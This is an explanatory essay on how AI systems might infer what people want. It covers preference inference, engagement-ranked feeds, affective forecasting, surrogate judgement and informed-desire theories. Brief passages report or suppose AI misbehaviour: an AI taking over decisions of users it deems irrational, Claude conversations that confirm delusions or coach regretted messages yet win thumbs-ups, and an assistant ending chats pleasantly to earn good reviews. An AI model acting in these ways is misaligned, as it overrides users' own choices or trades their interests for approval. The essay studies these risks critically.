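Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that more data would not solve these problems. They consider an AI that tries to infer what a person wants from her actions, which are all it can observe. They model the person as a reward function, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is how she turns wants into actions, including all her mistakes.

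Suppose Alice orders a burger every evening. All of these explanations fit:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Burgers more than health | She picks what she wants most. |
| Health more than burgers | She gives in to temptation when she is tired. |
| Above all, to avoid burgers | She always picks what she wants least. |
| Nothing in particular | She orders burgers whatever she wants. |

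The proof is short. Any reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly when it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Watching Alice for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI can predict what she would do in every situation. An AI that acts on the wrong explanation can do a lot of damage. Whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits her behaviour and under which its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

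Scientists usually discard silly explanations, like the last two in the table, by preferring simple ones. Surprisingly, this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Once we have described her behaviour, "She wants to do exactly what she does" is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account is longer because it has to include when she gets tired, how much tiredness affects her and which temptations she can resist. Reversing both parts of an explanation, so that she wants the opposite and always fails to get it, adds almost nothing to its length.

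Part of this argument is informal. The measure depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are complex but don't prove it. But the basic point, that we can't separate wants from errors using behaviour alone, doesn't depend on simplicity.

People still guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and an AI also needs some to infer what people want.

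The most common assumption in machine learning about how people choose is that they are roughly rational, with random slips. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula, in which the probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × the expected utility of *c*). The higher *β* is, the more reliably the person picks the better option. This lets a system recover preferences from behaviour, but the system also treats every regular mistake as a preference. If Alice orders a burger on nine evenings out of ten, the formula implies that she values burgers more than the alternative. If she orders them because long days at work wear her down, and orders more during a worse month, the system will infer that she has come to value burgers more.

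A developer could instead program in known biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, but the system would then misread choices caused by any bias missing from the list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, decisions made after longer thought count for more, so Alice's carefully considered request to refuse unhealthy food would outweigh an order she makes in ten seconds. This is plausible, though long deliberation can be a symptom of anxiety, and someone who agonises over every meal may be better off with the quick decision.

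Another option is to examine the person's thought process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who bets against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win his money, having worked out that his cards are probably worse, or to flatter him by losing, having concluded from his confidence that his cards are better. Her bet is the same either way, but we could tell which she wanted if we could see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face. We would still need to know what the processes in her head mean. In ordinary life we would watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that behaviour would also rely on assumptions about people.

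This matters for paternalism because an AI's claim that someone "really" wants something else always rests on such an assumption, and people disagree about which assumptions are right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. They also warn that an AI has a reason to take over a person's decisions if it regards her as irrational and maximises what it takes to be her real preferences. Their formal model does not represent a person's right to decide for herself, so nothing in it counts against this.

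### Counting only choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel try to judge what is better for people without deciding what they really want. They suggest that we treat one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold under every condition that might sway her without changing what she gets, such as the time of day, the default setting or the order of the menu.

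Suppose Alice's assistant sometimes asks in the morning what she wants for dinner and sometimes in the evening. In the morning she picks salad over a burger, and in the evening she picks the burger. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank the two, so the assistant can't use it to choose between them. But if she picks each of them over cold pizza whenever she is asked, then under the rule both are better for her than cold pizza, and the assistant can rule out the pizza.

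This approach is attractively modest because it treats Alice's morning and evening choices equally. But it tends to give no verdict in the cases where someone might want to protect her. If her choices never changed with the time of day or the way the assistant asked, there would be less reason to suspect a mistake. A single odd choice can also cancel a verdict supported by a hundred others, so collecting more data under more conditions can only reduce the number of verdicts the rule gives.

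Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow us to discard choices when we have independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to London sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car. We know they didn't notice the traffic, so we don't infer that they wanted to be run over. Discarding the choice seems obviously right, as it does for Mill's man on the unsafe bridge.

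It is less obvious whether we may discard Alice's evening orders, because she knows what she is ordering. Tiredness might distort her evening choices, but in the morning she might have forgotten how good a burger tastes after a long day. Psychological evidence can help us judge how well people predict and control themselves, but it can't by itself settle which choices should count, so anyone who discards one set is making a normative assumption.

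### Engagement as evidence

Social media companies apply revealed preference to billions of choices. Their ranking systems predict which posts a user will click, share or linger over, and show more of them. Critics usually object that the companies do this for advertising money. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that ranking posts this way could make users worse off even on a platform that cared only about them.

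They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would probably have been fine.

In their model, each user has two decision-makers. An impulsive one reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a thoughtful one decides whether to open the app and when she has had enough. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the thoughtful side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the impulsive side wants the next post, in which case the user carries on whatever the thoughtful side thinks. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". Each post is worth *v* on average while the thoughtful side is interested and nothing afterwards, and it always costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.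 For a user who opens the app, this gives:

- average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average benefit to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the posts she wants to see, and the second covers those she sees because she can't stop. The table below shows the results for a user with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | Average posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
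|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0 | 5 | 5 |
| *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| *q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| *q* = 0.8, *p* = 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| *q* = 0.9, *p* = 0 | 10 | 10 |

In both of the last two rows, the user views ten posts on average, but she gets twice as much out of the app as she did at the start in one case and nothing in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these cases apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, engagement rises until the user suddenly quits, because her thoughtful side decides the app is no longer worth opening. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

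In their model, content that is hard to put down can still be good for users, because it may be more enjoyable. Engagement and benefit then rise together up to a point. They also assume that the preferences of a user's thoughtful side are the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption, like those above. It is reasonable for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and regrets it, but less so for someone whose thoughtful side disapproves of all idle pleasure.

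Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a conflict on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Without first seeing the tweets in their feeds, the users rated them all in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

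Overall, users liked the engagement-based selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking favoured political tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the other side, and users said these made them feel worse about their opponents. Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so at least for politics, time spent seems not to have matched what users said they wanted. The effects were modest and measured at a single point in time, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

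Asking users what they want to see does not always reveal what is good for them, because people can sincerely ask for a feed that flatters them. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on stated preferences by choosing the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from a pool of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. With a larger pool, the feed might have included civil tweets from opponents.

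The conflict may also lie within what people engage with. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users and, as the title suggests, traced the mismatch between feeds and users' values to tensions in that engagement.

### Written instructions or past choices

Should Alice tell a personal assistant what she wants or let it learn from what she does? *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two approaches in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while writing, and the AI's decisions could determine their bonus, which gave them a reason to write good instructions.

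Ellis and Huang then gave one copy of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's 13 choices and another copy the written instructions. Both predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with past choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy with instructions 71%. An AI given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time. With just two well-chosen decisions, the AI predicted as accurately as it did with the written instructions.

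The difference is statistically clear but small, less than half a question out of 13. It seems to come mostly from how people write their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a participant's choices, the success rate rose to 73%, though Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long. The advantage of past choices was largest for people whose choices departed from standard economic theory. Such preferences are probably hard to put into words. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but choose the bigger prize when both chances are cut to a quarter.

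Results varied widely from person to person. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the rest did equally well with either. Participants were bad at telling which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. AI models also differed in how they handled conflicts between past choices and instructions, so Alice's dinner might depend on which company's model she uses. When given both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

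We should be careful about applying these results to Alice. Lotteries have clear odds and prizes, and they involve no cravings, promises or long-term plans. More importantly, Ellis and Huang scored each AI by how well it predicted what people would choose next, which is sensible when the aim is to copy someone's choices. But by that measure, an AI that had learned from Alice's past dinner orders would score well by predicting another burger, while her written request to eat better would count as misleading. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases where stated and revealed preferences differ, and note that it may then be unclear what the person truly prefers.

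An AI may also be able to predict some of a new user's preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans pairs of invented life stories that differed in income, length of life and other features, and asked which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's answer better than another person's answer did. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in roughly 86–92% of pairs. But the study doesn't establish whether an AI can work out a particular person's preferences, and people with unusual tastes have the most to lose from an assistant that assumes they are like everyone else.

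### Beyond preferences

Much AI training relies on the same kind of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the general approach *preferentist*. They reject its assumptions that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should do so, and that an AI serves a person by satisfying her preferences, or a group by satisfying their combined preferences.

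They mainly object that a preference is only a ranking, without the reasons behind it. If Alice prefers one answer about her diet to another, this doesn't show whether she found it more honest, shorter or more flattering, though her reason matters a great deal for what the AI should say next time. They argue that people often build their preferences on the spot from values such as health, beauty or friendship, so a system that learns only the ranking will often guess wrongly in new situations.

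People may also have no ranking between some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. A utility function gives each option a number, so it can't represent this. Such gaps appear in experiments too. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that don't fit standard models of rational preference.

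A preferentist can reply that none of this requires giving up preferences. People also have preferences about reasons, and a richer model could include them or leave some options unranked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several such models, and admit that simple utility functions are useful because they are compact. But they still argue that the goal should change, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

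This has some advantages in Alice's case. A good human assistant who had watched her order burgers for a year and heard her resolve to stop would probably mention the resolution and ask what she wants, rather than try to calculate her true preference from the orders. But people disagree about how far he should go if she then tells him to mind his own business. A standard negotiated by others also takes part of that decision away from her, so its supporters have to explain why she should accept it.

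## How well people judge what will be good for them

Alice would have more reason to accept limits that other people negotiated if she were a poor judge of her own good. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people judge what is good for them, usually by asking them to predict how something will make them feel, or what they will do, and then checking whether they were right.

### Predicting feelings

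The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert did much of the research on *affective forecasting*, or predicting one's own feelings. In a 1998 study, they and several colleagues asked assistant professors to predict how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a refusal to make them unhappy for years, but people who had been refused tenure were not much less happy than those who had received it.

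People often overestimate how much an event will affect their happiness, an error Wilson and Gilbert call the *impact bias*. One cause is that they think about the event and forget what else will be going on in their lives. College football fans, for example, expected a win or a loss to affect their happiness more than it did, but their predictions improved when they first thought about how they would spend the following days. Another cause is that people underestimate how well they will cope.

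According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad, though there are exceptions. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) studied 49 patients with kidney failure who spent about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld device that beeped at random times, and at each beep they rated their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, they recalled the week and imagined how they would feel if their health were different.

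| Average mood | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled after the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined without ever having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

Healthy people expected to feel mildly miserable on dialysis, but dialysis patients mostly felt fairly good. The difference was 1.7 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The patients thought they would have been much happier if they had never fallen ill, but healthy people were hardly happier than they were. The small gap in measured mood between the two groups was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real difference of 0.1 or 0.2.

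Only about a third of the patients approached agreed to take part, but those who declined reported similar moods on a questionnaire. A more serious worry is that "very pleasant" may mean something different to a person who has been ill for years. *Are They Really That Happy?*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, addresses this worry. Riis and colleagues report that the gap between patients' and healthy people's ratings persists on scales that people can't reinterpret in this way.

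The result still concerns mood, and Riis and colleagues accept that people also care about things like meaning, achievement and identity. A healthy woman who dreads dialysis may be wrong about how she would feel but right that she would lose a career she loves. A hedonist would say she has misjudged what is good for her, while a desire theorist might not. Either way, if she refuses treatment because she expects constant misery, her doctor or AI assistant should tell her how patients actually feel.

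### A dispute about the question

In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the impact bias by asking a confusing question. In a typical study, people imagine an event, such as their candidate losing an election, and predict how happy they will be "in general". After the election, the researchers ask them how happy they are in general, without mentioning the result. Levine and colleagues suspected that people had answered the first question by predicting how they would feel about the election.

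Researchers surveyed 394 American students before and after the 2008 presidential election. John McCain's supporters who were later asked about their general happiness were far happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Other McCain supporters, who were asked how happy they were about Barack Obama's victory, were about as unhappy as they had predicted. In a follow-up with 200 students, three quarters of those asked how they would feel "in general" said they had taken the question to mean how they would feel when the election came to mind.

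Levine and colleagues then combined the results of 84 forecasting studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.55 standard deviations. The overestimate was 0.80 when researchers waited and then asked how people felt in general, 0.37 when they waited and asked how people felt about the event, and about zero when they asked about the event immediately. The 0.37 estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily, since the data fit anything from no bias to one almost as large as 0.80.

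Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out many studies that contradicted it, classified studies badly, miscoded some, and merged experimental conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. They argued that the claim of accuracy no longer held once these errors were fixed. Levine's group answered that the pattern remains after the proposed exclusions and recoding.

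Even if Levine's group is right, people can still make bad decisions this way. Someone deciding whether to move abroad for a job could accurately predict how she will feel whenever she thinks about the move and still not know how it will affect her life as a whole, which is what she needs to know. But the mistake may be easy to reduce. In another of the group's experiments, students predicted how happy they would be in general after a disappointing exam grade. Those who first answered two short questions, about their feelings towards the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, predicted 5.1 on a nine-point scale, while the others predicted 4.3. An assistant could ask similar questions without trying to talk the person out of a choice.

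### Hunger and screen time

People also tend to assume that they will want later what they want now, which economists call *projection bias*. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had about 200 office workers in Amsterdam choose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The researchers also varied whether the snack would arrive when people were usually hungry or usually full.

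Workers chose a snack to be delivered the following week. Among those whose snack would arrive when they were full, 26% of those who chose on a full stomach picked something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar, compared with 42% of those who chose while hungry. For snacks that would arrive when they were hungry, the figures were 56% and 78%. People allowed for their future hunger, but they were also swayed by their present hunger, which looks like a real mistake because it had no bearing on what they would enjoy a week later.

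When the snacks arrived, the researchers let people change their minds, and many swapped fruit for chocolate. It is harder to call this a mistake because, as with Alice's morning salads and evening burgers, we would have to say which choice was right.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied a similar conflict in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave a random group an app for setting daily limits on their own phone use. Over the next 12 weeks, this group spent 22 minutes (16%) less per day than the others on social media, web browsers and YouTube. Setting limits was voluntary, so presumably many expected to use their phones more than they wanted to. The researchers also paid some participants to cut back for three weeks. For three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day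 less, which suggests that habit drives part of the use.

Participants slightly underestimated how much they would use their phones, so they were only partly aware of the problem. From these results and an economic model, Allcott and his co-authors estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The model treats what people want in advance as their real preference, which is a normative assumption like those in the previous section. Even on that assumption, more than two thirds of that use is not due to a lack of self-control, so an assistant that treated all scrolling as weakness would usually be wrong.

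### When people predict well

Payday loans are small, very expensive loans that people take out to cover expenses until their next pay cheque. Customers of one large lender were nearly right, on average, about how likely they were to borrow again, although critics often say that borrowers fool themselves about how soon they will get out of debt. For *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman asked these customers to estimate their chance of borrowing again within eight weeks. The average answer was 70%, and 74% borrowed again. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance, but the rest were right on average.

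The researchers also asked 103 experts on payday lending and behavioural economics to guess the results. The experts expected the average borrower to be far too optimistic. On this question, the people who might have designed protections for borrowers were less accurate than the borrowers themselves.

Accurate predictions don't show that the loans are good for people. Borrowers were willing to pay for an incentive to stay out of debt, which suggests they expected to borrow more than they would like. In the researchers' model, banning payday loans makes borrowers worse off, while limiting repeat borrowing might help them. Some borrowers may also have been too pessimistic and others too optimistic, with their errors cancelling out in the average.

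Another way to look for mistakes is to ask whether people choose what they think will make them happiest. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones put this question to about 2,700 people in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). One scenario offered a choice between a job with a high salary and little sleep and one with a lower salary and more sleep. In 83% of cases across the scenarios, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier.

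In the remaining cases, people often had reasons for choosing the other option, such as a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness or social status. Someone who takes a demanding job to support her parents may have considered her own happiness too. An assistant that "corrected" her choice would be imposing hedonism on her. The choices were hypothetical, though, and the study didn't check whether people had predicted their happiness correctly.

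These studies suggest that people judge best when they have made a similar choice before and seen how it turned out. Most payday borrowers had taken out such loans before, but few healthy people have been on dialysis. If this is right, a first loan calls for a stronger warning than a tenth, even though the tenth might worry an outsider more.

### Whether others do better

Evidence that people misjudge their own good supports overruling them only if someone else would judge it better. In medicine, relatives often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves. In *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates do this, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and the surrogates tried to predict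 their answers.

The surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing on a yes-or-no question. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. The score may slightly understate how well they knew the patients, since patients sometimes change their own answers over time. But it is still low for people who had often known the patient for decades.

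Strangers who have had the relevant experience can sometimes judge what will be good for a person better than that person can. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Gilbert, Wilson and two colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her own date with him, and their predictions were off by about half as much. Most participants had expected the profile to be more useful.

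An AI could collect thousands of reports from people who have taken a certain job or lived with a certain illness. These reports would help most people more than a clever guess about their personality would. They would be less useful to someone with unusual tastes, and she might not know her tastes were unusual until she had taken the job or lived with the illness herself.

AI systems can also predict what a particular person will choose. But in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, most of the AI's success came from general patterns in people's choices, since it did only somewhat worse without information about the person. Its score isn't directly comparable with the 68% for relatives, because choosing between lotteries is very different from choosing whether to go on a ventilator.

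For patients who can't communicate, Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) have proposed a "personalised patient preference predictor", a language model trained on the patient's own writing and records. It would be useful if it predicted the patient's wishes better than relatives do. But an assistant that overrules people who can speak for themselves has to judge better than they do, and it has to predict what will be good for them, not just what they will ask for.

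A more direct test is whether people who take an AI's advice end up better off. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials from 2025, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being from sustained use of AI. In one of them, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had British adults talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, they were no better off than people who had only chatted casually with the AI. GPT-4o is now an old model, and one short conversation gives it little opportunity to improve someone's life. Still, people seem ready to follow an AI's advice before anyone has shown that it helps them.

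### What a thumbs-up shows

AI companies can easily find out whether users like an answer, often by letting them click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Who's in Charge?* offers some of the most detailed evidence on whether this approval shows that an answer was good for the user. Its four authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, used Claude models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that the AI might be leading users away from the truth or from their own values.

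In this paper, someone is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. It rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the conversation might distort | Moderate | Severe |
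|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief. | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information. |
| Values | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong. | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI. |
| Actions | The user hands over some important decisions. | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 daily cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software. These rates are only rough, because the AI's ratings were checked with a lenient test: they were within one level of a human's more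 than 95% of the time, on a scale with only four levels.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. Summaries of these conversations, which don't quote users exactly, include phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following an AI's advice don't always come back to tell it.

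The approval data came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions all received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Approval fell well below average only where there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, and those signs often included regret. Users seem to have rated harmful conversations poorly mainly when they noticed the harm.

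This doesn't show that people like being misled, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated more cautious answers. People who choose to leave ratings may also be unusual. But the pattern held across different topics, so it isn't explained only by people giving more thumbs-ups when they talk about their relationships.

The paper also suggests that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and it doesn't treat deferring as bad in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and a tired parent may be glad to let an AI write a difficult email to the school. The measure of potential can't distinguish this parent from someone who later feels that the message "wasn't me". If most of the highly rated conversations are like the parent's, the users may be right to approve of them, and an assistant that kept asking them to examine their values would be a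 nuisance.

Instead of using raw thumbs-ups, companies can train their systems with a preference model, a program that scores answers according to which ones people are likely to prefer. The researchers also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers the model scored highest did little to change how common disempowering answers were. So the model didn't reward disempowerment as strongly as the user ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage it either.

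### Asking again weeks later

A company could instead ask users what they think once they have seen the results. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a research note on possible AI tools, describes feeds full of posts that people "would be happy about having viewed weeks later". The system would ask users to rate some posts after a few days, interview them occasionally, and combine their answers with evidence of what naturally draws them in. The proposal is untested, and Forethought doubts that people can accurately judge in retrospect which posts were useful to them.

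Waiting has clear advantages, because the person is no longer hungry or angry and knows whether her ex replied. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Afterwards, about 80% said the break had been good for them, and many went on to use Facebook less. But their measured well-being had improved by only about 0.09 standard deviations. They may have gained something the well-being questions missed, or told themselves that the effort had been worthwhile.

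Memory can also mislead people about their experiences. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When they had to repeat one of the two, most chose the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. They seem to have judged each trial largely by how it ended. An assistant could exploit this to get good reviews by ending every conversation pleasantly.

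Asking people later whether they approve is least useful when the AI has changed the standards they judge by. In *Who's in Charge?*, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and didn't express regret, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships. Many would presumably still have approved a month later, just as the soothed Alice approves of her burgers.

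Later approval is more informative when there is a comparison group. A company could randomly decide whether its assistant suggests that a user wait before sending an angry message, then ask both groups some weeks later how things turned out. It could also check facts, such as whether the two people are still speaking. Without a comparison group, even an honest answer may be poorly informed. A woman whose assistant talked her out of leaving her job may be grateful for years without ever knowing what would have happened if she had left.

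## What a better-informed self would want

The woman whose assistant talked her out of leaving her job knows only one of the two lives she could have had. Someone who knew both could judge better, and many philosophers have proposed that a person's good is whatever a fully informed and rational version of her would want. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces these *full-information accounts* back to Mill, who thought that people who know two options well are the right judges of which is better. The accounts are attractive because they allow people to be wrong about their own good without judging that good by anyone else's values. For example, pineapple can be good for someone who has never tasted it and doesn't want it, if she would love it.

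### Harsanyi's version and Railton's

In a well-known 1977 account, the economist John Harsanyi held that the only test of what is good for a person is her own preferences. By this he meant her "true" preferences, the ones she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. These may differ from the preferences she acts on.

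In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a different question. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the main passage. We imagine a man, A, and a version of him, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation and reasons faultlessly about how to get what he wants. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will upset his stomach. The informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

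Lonnie's case doesn't clearly separate the two versions, but an example about a blood test does. Suppose Alice wonders whether she has diabetes. A fully informed Alice already knows her blood sugar, so she has no use for a test. Read literally, Harsanyi's formula implies that a test would do the real Alice no good, which is absurd. Railton's ideal Alice knows that the real Alice lacks this information, so she wants her to take the test. Philosophers call the error in the literal reading the *conditional fallacy*. We imagine changing a person to find out what is good for her, but the change removes the reason it was good for her.

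Harsanyi could reply that he meant her preferences about the life of the real, uninformed Alice, but that is more or less Railton's view. It implies that an ideal adviser who takes people's weaknesses into account may recommend more protection than one who ignores them, which his defenders may not welcome. A perfectly rational Alice could keep ice cream in the freezer and eat a spoonful on Sundays, but knowing that the real Alice will finish the tub, she might want someone to hide it.

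### Can one mind know enough?

Full-information accounts assume that a single person could know what each of her possible lives would be like and rank them. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this is unworkable. Some things can apparently be learned only by living through them. If the ideal self tries out one life after another, the earlier lives will change how the later ones feel. After many first kisses, for example, she can't experience another as someone who has never kissed anybody. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next, she judges each from a different point of view, and her judgements may not agree when her memories return.

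Rosati (1995) raises a similar objection about character in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin (1995) illustrates it in a review of her paper with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate the first, a person needs sensibilities that she would have to lack to appreciate the second. Anyone who could switch between the two at will might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

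Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her argument doesn't affect less demanding accounts, such as one based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is *capable* of knowing. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately. A forum post, *Against utilitarianism*, suggests dropping the assumption that the ideal judge never errs, and a commenter on it adds that if equally informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, neither life may be better for her. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available, though he admitted that serious objections remained.

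The problem hardly affects Alice's choice of dinner, since she has eaten both salads and burgers. It is much worse when someone is deciding whether to become a nun or have a child. People have the least experience to go on in these decisions, so others have the most reason to doubt their forecasts. A protector would therefore most like to consult the ideal self about these decisions, but she gives the least guidance on them.

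### Does the ideal self speak for the person?

Rosati also argues that even if an ideal self could exist, the real person might have no reason to listen to her. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. Her ideal self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts them, and so would want the real woman to stop. But if the real woman has no empathy, she may not care what her ideal self wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

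In 1994 Sobel suggested that an ideal self might find the real person's life so limited that she would rather it ended, much as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. *Against utilitarianism* dismisses this as projecting human reactions onto an ideal judge. That dismissal seems too quick, because the judge is supposed to be an improved version of a particular human.

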